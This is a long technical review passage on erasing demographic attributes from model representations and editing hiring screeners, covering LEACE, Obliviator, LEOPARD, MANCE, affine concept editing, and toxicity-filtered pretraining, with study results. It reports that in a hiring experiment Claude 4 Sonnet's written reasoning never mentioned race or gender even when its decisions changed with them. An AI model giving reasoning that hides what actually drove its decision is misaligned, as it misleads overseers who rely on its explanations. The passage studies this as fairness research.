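Most experiments on text use Bias in Bios, a collection of short online biographies, each labelled with one of 28 professions and one of two genders. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, used 399,423 of these biographies. Before any erasure, their probe identified gender from the vectors of BERT, an older language model, 99.4% of the time, and a classifier predicted profession correctly 80% of the time. Some professions, such as nursing, are mostly female, so the dataset tests the difficult case in which the attribute and the task are associated, like group membership and driving licences in the earlier example.

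Researchers use DIAL, a collection of tweets, to predict either a tweet's sentiment (happy or sad) or whether it mentions another user. Papers call its sensitive attribute "race", but the labels distinguish African-American English from standard American English. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* acknowledges that these labels are proxies based on dialect and that the tweets' writers did not report their race. A Black writer who tweets in standard English is counted in the other group. Success on DIAL is therefore weak evidence that a method erases ethnicity, although it is relevant to the penalties for dialect described earlier.

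CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has 40 yes-or-no labels for each face, including "Male", "Young" and "Chubby". Researchers can use it to compare many attributes under the same conditions, but it has no label for ethnicity. None of the three datasets covers sexuality, religion or disability.

### Why the probe has to be new

Researchers learned to check erasure with a newly trained probe after an early method, adversarial training, failed. In adversarial training, a model learns its task while a second network, the adversary, learns to predict the attribute from the model's vectors. The training also adjusts the model to make the adversary fail. In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg trained text classifiers this way until the adversary did no better than chance. But a new classifier trained on the finished vectors predicted the writers' demographic traits well above chance, so the vectors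 still contained that information.

Word vectors had a similar problem. Some researchers had tried to remove gender bias by subtracting the gender direction from each word's vector, but Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that words with similar gender stereotypes still clustered together afterwards. A nonlinear classifier distinguished originally male-leaning words from female-leaning ones with about 89% accuracy, compared with 98% before the subtraction.

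Iterative nullspace projection (Ravfogel et al., 2020) removes more than one direction. It trains a linear probe, projects out its direction, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats until linear probes fail. Neural networks can still recover a lot of information about the erased attribute. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) tested erasing gender, flattery of the user and unsafe content from vectors from 13 language models. When erasure could lower accuracy on a related task by at most one point, a small neural network still scored an average of 14 points above the majority rate after nullspace projection and 18 points above it after LEACE.

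Some later methods were designed to defeat nonlinear probes, but they also left some information behind. Akbari and colleagues tested five earlier erasers, one of them adversarial, on vectors from BERT models fine-tuned for the task. Even the best of the five left 12 to 14 points of leakage, depending on the dataset.

### Matching whole distributions

LEACE equalises the groups' average vectors, but a neural network can also use differences in spread or shape. To remove those, an eraser needs a broader measure of dependence. Obliviator, the method that Akbari and colleagues propose, uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For n people, it compares two tables. K contains the similarity between each pair of people's vectors, which is near 1 for close neighbours and near 0 for distant ones. L records which pairs belong to the same group. Then

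HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH)

where H is a matrix that subtracts the averages. The result is high when people with similar vectors tend to belong to the same group. In the licence example, the scores that LEACE left still identified the group, so HSIC is above zero even though the covariance is zero. With unlimited data and a suitable measure of similarity, HSIC is zero only if the vectors and the attribute are independent.

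Obliviator repeats two steps. First, it trains a small neural network whose output has low HSIC with the attribute and high HSIC with the original vectors. Second, it selects the functions of that output that best track the original vectors while having no covariance with the attribute. It uses these functions as the input for the next round. A developer with labels for the main task can add them to both steps to protect that task.

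Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, keeps a chosen number of dimensions and discards the rest. It picks the dimensions that minimise a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = (average similarity within group 1) + (average similarity within group 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the groups)

If both groups have the same distribution, people are on average as similar to members of the other group as to members of their own, and the result is zero. The method works better after LEACE has removed the difference between the groups' averages. Keeping fewer dimensions removes more of the attribute but also more of the other information.

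The autoencoder that *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* introduced in October 2026 has an encoder e, which compresses each vector x to 512 numbers, and a decoder d, which tries to rebuild x from those numbers and the person's label c. Training minimises

‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(x), c)

The decoder receives the label separately, so the encoder can drop all information about the attribute without making the reconstruction worse. The HSIC term penalises the encoder for keeping any of that information, and the developer can raise λ to strengthen the erasure. After training, the developer uses only the 512 numbers the encoder outputs. Fitting the autoencoder requires labels for the attribute but not for the task.

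The table shows results for Bias in Bios with vectors from BERT. The largest gender group makes up about 54% of the data.

| | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Probe for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 99.4% | 80% | Standard small neural network |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% | Standard small neural network |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | Five-layer network, best of three |
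| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Five-layer network, best of three |
| Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% | Five-layer network, best of three |

The autoencoder preserved profession accuracy better, losing about six points while Obliviator lost 19 even with profession labels. The same researchers measured both, but they reported the best of five training runs for each method. A developer who trains once should therefore expect somewhat worse results.

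Much of the loss of accuracy depends on the model that produced the vectors. With profession labels, Obliviator kept about 70% profession accuracy on vectors from DeepSeek-7B, a larger model, with similar gender leakage. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss reflects how a particular model entangles gender and profession, and not necessarily a link in the real world. That can be only part of the explanation, because when base rates differ between groups, hiding the group sets a minimum error for any model.

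On DIAL, LEOPARD reduced the accuracy of predicting dialect from 88% to 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance, but accuracy on sentiment also fell, from 76% to 70%. Two older methods that reshape the vectors with neural networks did better on both measures. LEOPARD can only drop dimensions, and it had to drop all but 15 of them to bring dialect accuracy down to 57%.

Partial erasure can still make a classifier fairer. With the original BERT vectors, Saillenfest and Lemberger's classifier was better at recognising women's professions when those professions had many women, and men's when they had many men. The correlation between a profession's share of women and the classifier's advantage for women in it was 0.84. After LEOPARD reduced the vectors to 250 dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.13. The typical gap between the sexes in how often the classifier recognised someone's profession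 shrank less, from 0.156 to 0.106. Profession accuracy fell from 79.5% to 70.1%.

### Editing along the natural data

MANCE starts from the observation that real inputs occupy only a small part of the space of possible vectors. By one estimate, vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries varied in only 34 to 53 independent ways in one of the text datasets. An edit that pushes a vector out of this region may damage information that nobody meant to change. Avitan and colleagues therefore restrict each edit to directions in which similar real inputs differ. For each vector, MANCE does the following:

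1. Train a neural-network probe for the attribute and compute the direction in which its output changes fastest.
2. Find the vector's nearest neighbours among the unedited vectors, and keep only the part of that direction along which the neighbours vary.
3. Move the vector along the result, by at most a tenth of its average distance to those neighbours.

The editing runs for 60 rounds, with a new probe every eight, because each edit removes the easiest signal and a new probe may detect another. MANCE++ first applies LEACE and removes the two directions in which the groups' spread differs most.

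Avitan and colleagues ran 119 tests, 39 on text and 80 on CLIP vectors of CelebA faces. When the gender eraser could lower profession accuracy by at most five points, MANCE++ brought the gender probe down to chance on 12 of the 13 language models, while Obliviator did so on none. A version without the restriction to natural directions left six to ten points of leakage on average across the text tests, so the restriction seems to help. The comparison with Obliviator is less certain, because one of the paper's tables lists it as within the strictest limit on lost accuracy in 13 of the 39 text tests, and another lists it as within the limit in all 39.

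### How much depends on the probe

A probe can score at chance because the information is gone or because the probe is too weak to recover it. When Akbari and colleagues tested a simplified version of Obliviator with a single round, their neural-network probes scored at chance, but a support vector machine, another kind of nonlinear classifier, recovered gender about 80% of the time. The neural networks did as well as the support vector machine after the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, which showed that the gender information was still present but had been in a form that was hard for the networks to learn. For their main results, the researchers therefore used the highest score from three neural networks and seven support vector machines.

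Stronger probes may also explain why studies disagree about KRaM, an earlier nonlinear eraser. Saillenfest and Lemberger used a standard small network to predict gender after KRaM, and its accuracy was within three points of the majority rate. Akbari and colleagues used their ten probes on the same dataset and found at least eight points of leakage for every earlier method, including KRaM. The two teams may also have run KRaM differently.

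The MANCE results rest on a weaker test. The probe is a small, briefly trained network, and many of its scores exactly equal the majority rate, as they would if it gave the same answer for everyone. On Gemma 3 12B, the gender probe scored 53.9%, the majority rate, after LEACE, but 60.6% after LEACE and the removal of two further directions. The extra step works only from LEACE's output, so it cannot have added information about gender, and the probe must have missed that information the first time. Avitan and colleagues also chose the round with the lowest leakage using the same test examples that produced the reported score, which makes leakage look lower for any method with many rounds to choose from.

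Another reason to doubt a gender score of exactly chance is that profession accuracy on Bias in Bios fell by only 1.4 points on average after MANCE++. Professions differ in their share of women, so a good probe should usually be able to use profession to predict gender slightly more accurately than by always guessing the majority gender.

The autoencoder has passed harder tests on Bias in Bios, where a second neural network, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier all came within about three points of the majority rate. On the version of DIAL where the task is to predict mentions, the nearest-neighbour classifier still identified dialect 57.3% of the time, about seven points above chance. The researchers also tested for dependence without a probe, by checking whether HSIC was higher than with shuffled labels. They never detected dependence in 20 samples of 1,000 tweets,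 but with 5,000 tweets they detected it in 13 of the 20 samples. Some dialect information had therefore survived, and someone with a large archive could find it even if an auditor with a small sample did not.

LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to fit it, so an audit that reuses those data will miss the leakage that He and colleagues found on new data.

### Attributes tied to the task

How completely an attribute can be erased depends on what the developer wants to keep. In experiments on CelebA, Avitan and colleagues erased each attribute twice, once while protecting the five traits least correlated with it and once while protecting the five most correlated. When they erased "Male" and protected unrelated traits, such as narrow eyes and straight hair, the probe did no better than chance after MANCE++. The most correlated traits included lipstick, heavy makeup and the absence of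 a beard. When average accuracy on those traits could fall by at most three or five points, the probe still scored 37 points above the majority rate, and MANCE++ did no better than plain LEACE. Knowing whether someone wears lipstick allows a good guess at their sex, so no eraser could have hidden sex completely while keeping lipstick intact.

Akbari and colleagues deliberately created the same problem with DIAL. In one version of the data, half of the happy tweets and half of the sad ones were in African-American English. Reducing dialect accuracy to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. In another version, 80% of the happy tweets but 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, and the same degree of erasure lowered sentiment accuracy from 72.4% to 57.8%.

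The researchers attribute the loss to the skewed sample, which gives a poor estimate of how dialect and sentiment are related in general. Another reason follows from the base-rate theorem. If the two dialects are equally common, 80% of the tweets in one are happy and 20% in the other, so any predictor that treats the dialects alike must misclassify at least 30% of tweets in data with that skew. A company that fits an eraser to its past hiring decisions could have the same problem if prejudice had made ethnicity and success look closely related in those records.

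In artificial data, erasing an attribute can remove mainly the information that overlaps with it. Researchers tested the autoencoder on vectors generated from three hidden factors, making the attribute depend more and more on one of them. A probe for the attribute stayed at chance throughout. The two unrelated factors remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the related one became gradually harder to recover as the dependence grew.

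### Body size

The only result on body size in these experiments is for CelebA's "Chubby" label, which every method seemed to erase successfully, leaving between 0 and 0.7 points of leakage. Plain LEACE left none, as it did for other uncommon traits such as baldness and moustaches, but it left 37 points for "Male".

This is probably due more to the measure than to the erasers. Only about 6% of the faces in CelebA have the "Chubby" label, so a probe that always answers "no" is right about 94% of the time. Suppose 18 of 300 test faces have the label. A probe that correctly flags nine of them and wrongly flags nine others makes 18 mistakes, as many as one that always answers "no". Its measured leakage is therefore zero, even though half of the faces it flags have the label, compared with 6% of all the test faces. AUROC would detect this, but Avitan and colleagues report accuracy. The label also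 records how a face looked to an annotator, not the person's weight. These results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether developers can erase body size.

### From stored vectors to a working model

An edited vector can pass the test in storage and still be unusable in the model it came from. The later layers of a language model only accept vectors of a fixed length, and Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator's output may have a different length. MANCE keeps the length but needs the unedited vectors to find the neighbours of each new input. A company that used it to erase ethnicity from CV vectors would therefore have to keep the original vectors, which still contain that information.

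Erasure during text generation must also keep the text fluent. The autoencoder's developers tried to make Qwen2.5-7B less toxic by running its last-layer vector through the autoencoder at every step and decoding it with the label "non-toxic". The text became unusable, and its perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the original model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Decoding with the original label did similar damage, so the cause was reconstruction error, not the change in toxicity. They got fluent, less toxic text by adding only the difference between the toxic and non-toxic decoded versions to the original vector. This steers the model without erasing the concept, because the original vector stays in place along with much of what it contains.

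Someone who knows how an edit works may be able to reverse it. In the same experiments, one earlier method shifted and stretched the vectors by a fixed formula, after which new probes detected toxicity 71% of the time. When the researchers reversed the formula, probes detected it 85% of the time, almost the same as for untouched vectors. Projections such as LEACE and LEOPARD cannot be reversed this way, because they discard dimensions that nobody can restore from the edited vectors.

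Image generators are harder still to test, because users can ask for the same thing in many ways. EMMA, a benchmark published in 2025, tested methods for erasing concepts such as objects, celebrities and art styles from these models. Erased concepts came back when a prompt described them indirectly, and some methods amplified gender and ethnicity biases. Erasing one concept may therefore change how a model depicts unrelated groups.

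### The labels erasure needs

All these methods use labelled examples to learn what to erase. A company that wants to remove sexual orientation from its CV screener would first need CVs from people whose orientation it knows. It could ask volunteers, which raises the same problems as in monitoring, or it could guess, but then it would erase whatever its guesses were based on. Datasets must also be large to include enough people from rare groups. Avitan and colleagues fitted each text eraser to 7,200 examples. If 3% of those came from members of a minority religion, the eraser would have only about 216 examples from that group.

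Most of the tests also reduce the attribute to two values. LEOPARD can handle more, and on a set of word vectors it reduced the accuracy of predicting a three-way gender label to about 36%, against 33% for guessing. It cannot erase a continuous quantity such as body mass index unless the developer first divides it into classes, and differences within a class could then remain.

Tests for damage have similar gaps because they cover only the tasks that researchers chose to check. Erasing ethnicity from a CV's vector might also remove the fact that the candidate speaks Malay. If researchers tested only how well a classifier could identify the candidate's profession, the loss might go unnoticed until an employer needed a Malay speaker.

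## Editing attributes inside working models

Most erasure experiments tested saved vectors, so they show what a probe can recover, but a company that screens CVs needs to know who would get an interview. To find out, researchers edit the vectors while the model processes a CV, let the remaining layers run, and compare the decisions with those of the unedited model.

### Bias that returns with realistic prompts

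Karvonen and Marks ran the fullest test of this in hiring, using 111 real CVs from IT workers. They gave each CV to a model in several versions, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. The model answered "Yes" or "No" on whether to interview the candidate, in some runs after writing a sentence or two of reasoning. Any gap in interview rates must therefore come from the names and pronouns.

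Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal, and one explicitly ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups. These instructions worked in simple prompts, where the gaps for the four open models were about two percentage points or less. Then the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

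The bias disappeared when commercial models had to write out their reasoning first, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top tenth of candidates. The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible for the bias, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they deleted that language.

Later studies have mostly found bias in the same direction. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, only one model favoured White-sounding names. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations, using profiles that stated each candidate's race, gender and disability status. Models trained to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical White ones. They chose disabled candidates 6% less often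 than others. The researchers also compared ten of the models before and after the training that adapts a model to human preferences, and the effects were much larger afterwards. The earlier versions had almost ignored qualifications too, so part of the increase probably comes from models starting to use the profile at all.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but neither method found any mention of race or gender. They then read Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning for 63 CVs on which its decision had changed with the name and pronouns, and again found no mention of either. In one case the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and described her government IT experience as transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, partly for lacking experience at modern tech companies. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* offers similar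 evidence, reporting a correlation below 0.6 between bias in five models' reasoning and bias in their answers.

The gaps reached 7.6 points in the test described earlier, where a college alumni network was the only sign of race, and in another with a highly selective employer.

### Moving every CV to the midpoint

The remedy that Karvonen and Marks tested is affine concept editing, which moves every vector to the same neutral value along the direction that encodes an attribute. At each layer, it works like this:

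1. Run the model on texts that signal one group and texts that signal the other, and average the vectors for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each entry by its standard deviation, σ, so that entries with very large values do not dominate. Scale the result to length one. This is the direction u.
3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups along u.
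4. While the model processes a CV, replace each vector v with a vector v′ that has the value b along u.

In symbols:

u ∝ (r₁ − r₂) / σ

b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u)

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

In the two-entry example from the start, the average was (2, 5) for women's CVs and (2, 1) for men's. The direction u is (0, 1) and the midpoint b is 3, so every CV keeps its first entry and gets 3 as its second. For example, a CV at (7, 4) moves to (7, 3). Setting the second entry to zero would hide gender just as well, but zero is below both groups' averages, and the later layers may not have learned to handle such a value. In early trials, zeroing worked on Mistral and Gemma-2 but left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers.

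The researchers calculated one direction for race and one for gender, and applied both corrections to every token at every layer. They took the directions from short scenarios written by a language model, but the edit also worked on real CVs, leaving gaps that were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5 across the four open models and all the prompts. It also closed most of the gap between colleges, although the texts used to find the race direction didn't mention those colleges. This suggests the models encode race in a similar way whether they infer it from a name or a college, and makes it less likely that the gap came from the colleges' prestige.

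The side effects varied by model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the interview rates below are for realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
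| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting bias. Bias correction cannot fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. Even if the race and gender gaps had both been 12 points, the largest average gap in the study, raising everyone to the rate for Black women, the most favoured group, would have lifted the overall rate by only 12 points. The edit therefore seems to have made this model more lenient for some other reason as well. Neither measure shows whether an edited screener still picks the best candidates.

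An employer can use this method only on a model whose internal vectors it can change, which excludes most commercial models. The edit covers only the attributes and groups the developer chose. Neutralising race and gender would not remove the penalty for disability Wang, Shen and Thaler found. A company in Singapore would need at least three directions to separate four ethnic groups. Karvonen and Marks did not test sexuality or body size.

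### A race subspace that depends on the prompt

An earlier experiment was less successful. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, make university admissions and hiring decisions about invented applicants. Each profile listed a few qualifications and a name that suggested the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White. Gemma's bias in hiring more than doubled when it was told not to discriminate, and some other instructions made it reject everyone.

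The researchers then looked for a race subspace, a set of directions that together encode race. They took pairs of applicants and replaced the part of one applicant's vector that lay in the subspace with the same part of the other's:

h′ = (I − P)h₁ + Ph₂

Here h₁ and h₂ are the two applicants' vectors, I leaves a vector unchanged, and P keeps only the part in the subspace. Training adjusted the subspace until this replacement had the same effect on the decision as giving the first applicant the second one's name. For Gemma, the best subspaces had 500 of the vector's 2,048 dimensions, and the replacement produced the right decision in about 85% of test pairs.

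To reduce bias, the researchers replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races. They measured bias by giving the same qualifications to applicants from all four groups and taking the standard deviation of the four yes-or-no decisions. They averaged this over many profiles and multiplied by 100, so the score runs from 0, when race never changes the decision, to 50, when every profile is accepted for two groups and rejected for the other two. Gemma's score fell from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring.

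Deleting the subspace entirely worked better in admissions, where the score fell to 2.6, but in hiring it made the model reject every applicant. Rejecting everyone gives a perfect bias score of zero, so a developer also has to check the acceptance rate. Deleting 500 random dimensions also made the model reject everyone, so the damage may have come from removing so much of the vector, regardless of what the removed part encoded.

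Editing the subspace from admissions also reduced Gemma's bias in hiring, by 63%. But when the researchers presented profiles as bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, the edit cut the acceptance rate from 41% to about 4%. The edit also did poorly when the profile stated the applicant's race. Gemma had favoured White names, but it accepted only 19% of applicants described as White, compared with 57% to 71% of the others. Averaging the race subspace reduced this gap, but averaging the whole vector, including qualifications, did too, so the result is little evidence about the subspace itself. Transfer was even weaker for Llama.

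### Neurons and attention heads

A developer could also try to find the parts of a model that produce the bias. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained probes for race and ethnicity on three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. They searched the last four layers for neurons whose output pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe, and listed the words that each of these neurons made more likely.

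Few of these neurons were only about race. One in Llama promoted Chinese surnames such as Li and Wang, and another promoted "Jamaica", "Caribbean" and "Jazz". Some of the neurons for White patients promoted "Russian" and "Moscow", because the researchers had found them using clinical notes that gave only a patient's language or country, and Russian was the most common language among the White patients. Switching off these neurons to hide race could also affect what the model writes about Russia.

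The researchers then asked the models to infer a patient's race from such notes. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. To correct this, the researchers reversed the effect of selected neurons and multiplied it by five. Reversing the neurons tied to explicit racial terms, such as "Asian", removed the most common error in all three models, and Llama then answered correctly in about 80% of the cases it had got wrong. Reversing the neurons tied to countries and languages left much of the bias, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same clues. Multiplying the reversed effect by 20 made one model give unusable answers 63% of the time.

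This experiment had almost the opposite aim to the hiring studies, since success meant attributing race more accurately. Hu and colleagues report the edits' results on patients the models had misclassified, and these results don't show whether the edited models failed to recognise patients who really were Asian.

Image models raise the same problem. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, which move information between parts of an image. They used a version of CLIP with 384 heads to classify 25,416 photographs by profession. The model labelled 78% of female doctors and 39% of male doctors as nurses.

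The researchers compared each head's output with CLIP's vectors for words about professions, gender and age. They selected four heads that seemed to encode gender and replaced each one's output with its average over all images, so that it no longer varied between images. Overall gender bias, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.381 to 0.362, while accuracy rose slightly. Doing the same to four random heads from the same layers left the bias unchanged on average. The effect on doctors was much larger, with the share of female doctors that the model recognised rising from 13% to 30%. Accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 points, because the same heads had made the model more likely to label pictures "nurse".

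The method failed for age. Replacing three heads that seemed to encode age reduced age bias only from 0.224 to 0.222. The model recognised 89% of young guards but 45% of older ones before the edit, and the gap was no smaller afterwards. Age may be spread across many parts of the network, or the method may be bad at finding it. There was also less age bias to remove, and the test had only 29 photographs of older guards. Yasser and colleagues present the method as a way to diagnose bias and advise against relying on it to remove it.

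### Effects on other biases

An edit aimed at one attribute can change how a model treats another. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early example. Anthropic had used dictionary learning to find millions of directions, called features, inside Claude 3 Sonnet, and had labelled them by the texts that activated them. It took 29 features related to social bias and politics, added different amounts of each to the model's vectors, and measured bias with multiple-choice questions.

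Turning up a feature that responded to discussions of gender bias increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views changed answers about immigration more than a feature for immigration did. But two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, reduced bias in all nine categories tested, with some of the largest reductions for age, disability and physical appearance. Moderate steering did little harm to general knowledge, but stronger steering could make the model unusable. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) handles the same tradeoff by testing a range of strengths and recording bias and accuracy at each.

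Unlike affine concept editing, feature steering adds the same amount to everyone's vector, so the gap between group averages stays the same. In the two-entry example, adding 2 to the second entry would move the women's average from 5 to 7 and the men's from 1 to 3, leaving the difference at 4. Steering can change how the model responds to gender, but gender would be as easy to read from the vectors as before.

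In Shan and Mueller's experiments, the side effects depended on how they chose which features to switch off. They compared features that strongly affected the model's answer with features that were merely active when a group was present. For race, switching off the first kind reduced stereotypes about professions by 34% and made the model only 2% worse at matching names to racial groups. Switching off one selection of the second kind barely reduced the stereotypes and made the model 14.5% worse at matching names.

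The results for education were the opposite. Switching off the features that most affected the answer increased bias by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for almost every profession. Switching off the features that were merely active worked better. Even the successful edit for race made the model's guesses more skewed for some jobs, such as janitor and carpenter, though it made them more even for engineers and developers.

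### Why the results differ

Part of the contrast between the two hiring studies comes from how they measured bias. Karvonen and Marks compared average interview rates. Suppose a model accepts ten CVs only under a Black name and another ten only under a White name. The average gap is zero, although all 20 outcomes depended on race. Nguyen and Tan used a score that counts all 20.

The edit looks more effective when measured by average hiring rates than by the bias score. Before the edit, Gemma hired 69.5% of White applicants and 62% of Black applicants, the groups with the highest and lowest rates. Afterwards, the rates for all four groups were between 66% and 67.5%. The largest gap fell by 80%, from 7.5 points to 1.5, while the bias score fell by only 38%. In the CV study too, race may have affected more of the edited models' decisions than the small average gaps suggest.

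The methods also differ in ways that could explain the poor transfer between prompts. Nguyen and Tan fitted 500 dimensions to the decisions a model made under one prompt format, so those dimensions could easily include details of that format. Karvonen and Marks used one direction per attribute, averaged over many scenarios. They also edited every token at every layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited only the last token at one layer. Editing every token at every layer makes it harder for later layers to recover race from the candidate's name.

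Model size may matter too. Shan and Mueller found that a model with two billion parameters matched names to racial groups correctly 62% of the time, and one with nine billion did so 95% of the time. A smaller model may therefore have a less consistent representation of race to edit. *Fairness Pruning* (2026), which looks for biased neurons in models with fewer than four billion parameters, leaves open whether its findings hold for larger ones.

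Some tasks are also easier to fix than others. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a 2024 paper by Marks and colleagues, reported that switching off gender-related features removed bias from a classifier of professions trained on online biographies. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* objects that features for particular words would have been enough. The result does not show that a method can find gender when the clues are spread throughout a CV. The college test is harder, and affine concept editing passed it, but nobody appears to have published a direct replication on the models employers use in late 2026.

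### Tasks that need the attribute

MMLU is a poor test of whether an edit harms tasks that depend on knowing someone's group, because most of its questions have nothing to do with demographics. The name-matching test that Shan and Mueller used is more relevant. Their best edits for race and gender passed it, but matching "Ming" with "Asian" covers only a small part of what a model might need to know.

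A developer could test the edited model's difference awareness with questions such as whether a shop that bans headwear must allow a hijab. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) leaves out factual questions of this kind because a model may fail them simply because it lacks the relevant knowledge, but comparing the same model's answers before and after the edit would solve that problem.

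The hiring experiments changed only the candidate's name, pronouns or college, so the right decision never depended on the candidate's group. Among real applicants, group membership and qualifications can be correlated, and editing could then cause another kind of damage that these experiments could not have detected. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) studied such correlations mathematically and with seven datasets, two of them of chest X-rays, in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* They found that forcing a model's representations to be independent of demographic traits can make bias harder to reduce and even create new bias. Affine concept editing does not enforce full independence, so the harm may be smaller, but to find out, a developer would have to test the edited model on real applicants whose qualifications are known.

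Different decisions by the same model may also need different corrections. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models rated women as more qualified and hireable than men but recommended lower pay for them. An edit that equalised interview rates might not close the pay gap, so an employer using the model for both decisions would have to check both.

### Whether an edited model still represents the attribute

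Karvonen and Marks first describe their method as removing a model's ability to represent or process demographic attributes. Later they explain that they only try to neutralise those attributes' influence on decisions, and that the model may keep its concepts of race and gender. The second description fits the method better, because the edit doesn't change the model's weights and the concepts return in full when the company turns it off. Hu and colleagues describe their own edits similarly, and argue that representations of race are not inherently a problem and that bias comes from how a model uses them.

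With the edit on, the model may still attribute a race to the candidate. Affine concept editing makes the groups equal along one direction, but linear guardedness requires their whole average vectors to match. Suppose the averages differ by (3, 4), and the two entries have standard deviations of 1 and 2. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation gives the direction (3, 2). After an edit along that direction, the averages still differ by about (−0.9, 1.4), which a linear probe could use. The remaining signal could be weaker or stronger in practice, because the researchers calculated the averages on invented scenarios and applied the edit to real CVs. They measured the model's decisions but did not report how well a new probe, or the edited model itself, could guess a candidate's race.

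This may not matter to an employer worried about discrimination, as long as the attribute no longer affects who gets an interview. It matters more for privacy, since someone with access to the edited vectors might still be able to infer a candidate's race, and anyone who can run the model can remove the edit. The bias could also return under a new prompt because the concept is still in the model, so the employer would need to repeat the tests whenever it changed the job description, the instructions or the model.

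## Training experiments on filtering and abuse detection

Editing a trained model leaves its concepts of race and gender in place. A developer who wants to remove a concept could instead use a pretraining filter, which is a word list or classifier that removes documents before training starts. The main objection is that a model trained on fewer examples of abuse will be worse at recognising it. Researchers test this by training models on different data and comparing how well they detect toxic text. These experiments vary the amount of toxic text, not the amount of text about particular groups, so they provide only indirect evidence about identity concepts.

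### Models trained with and without toxicity filters

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large controlled experiment. The researchers trained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters each, some of them on filtered versions of C4, a large collection of English web pages. The main filter used Perspective API, a classifier that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. The researchers removed every document that scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents, and a word-list filter, which removed any page containing a listed obscenity.

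Next, they trained each model further on labelled examples to identify toxic text (fine-tuning) and scored it on four test sets. They also gave the models prompts that tend to draw out toxic text and used Perspective API to rate the continuations. The changes below are relative to the model trained on all of C4.

| Filter | Documents kept | Identifying toxic text | Generating toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
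| Inverse (least toxic removed) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Threshold 0.95 | 98% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Word list | 79% | −1.8% | −25.6% |

Every filter that removed toxic text made the model worse at identifying it, and the inverse filter made it better. Most of the losses were small. Only the strictest filter caused large ones, mainly on hard cases. With that filter, the model's score fell by less than two points on two of the test sets. On two rounds of DynaHate, a collection of examples that people wrote to fool classifiers, it fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. The DynaHate results are probably more relevant, because real moderation systems also face people who write to avoid detection.

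The strictest filter also removed 39% of the training data, which could have made the model worse at everything, and its scores on unrelated question-answering tasks fell by 2.7% on average. But tests on the Pile, a dataset drawn from 22 sources, suggest that the content removed matters more than the amount. Removing all the code and mathematics, 19% of the data, left toxicity identification almost unchanged (+0.2%). Removing the books, which made up 7% of the data and contained much more profane and toxic text than most other sources, lowered it by 1.3%.

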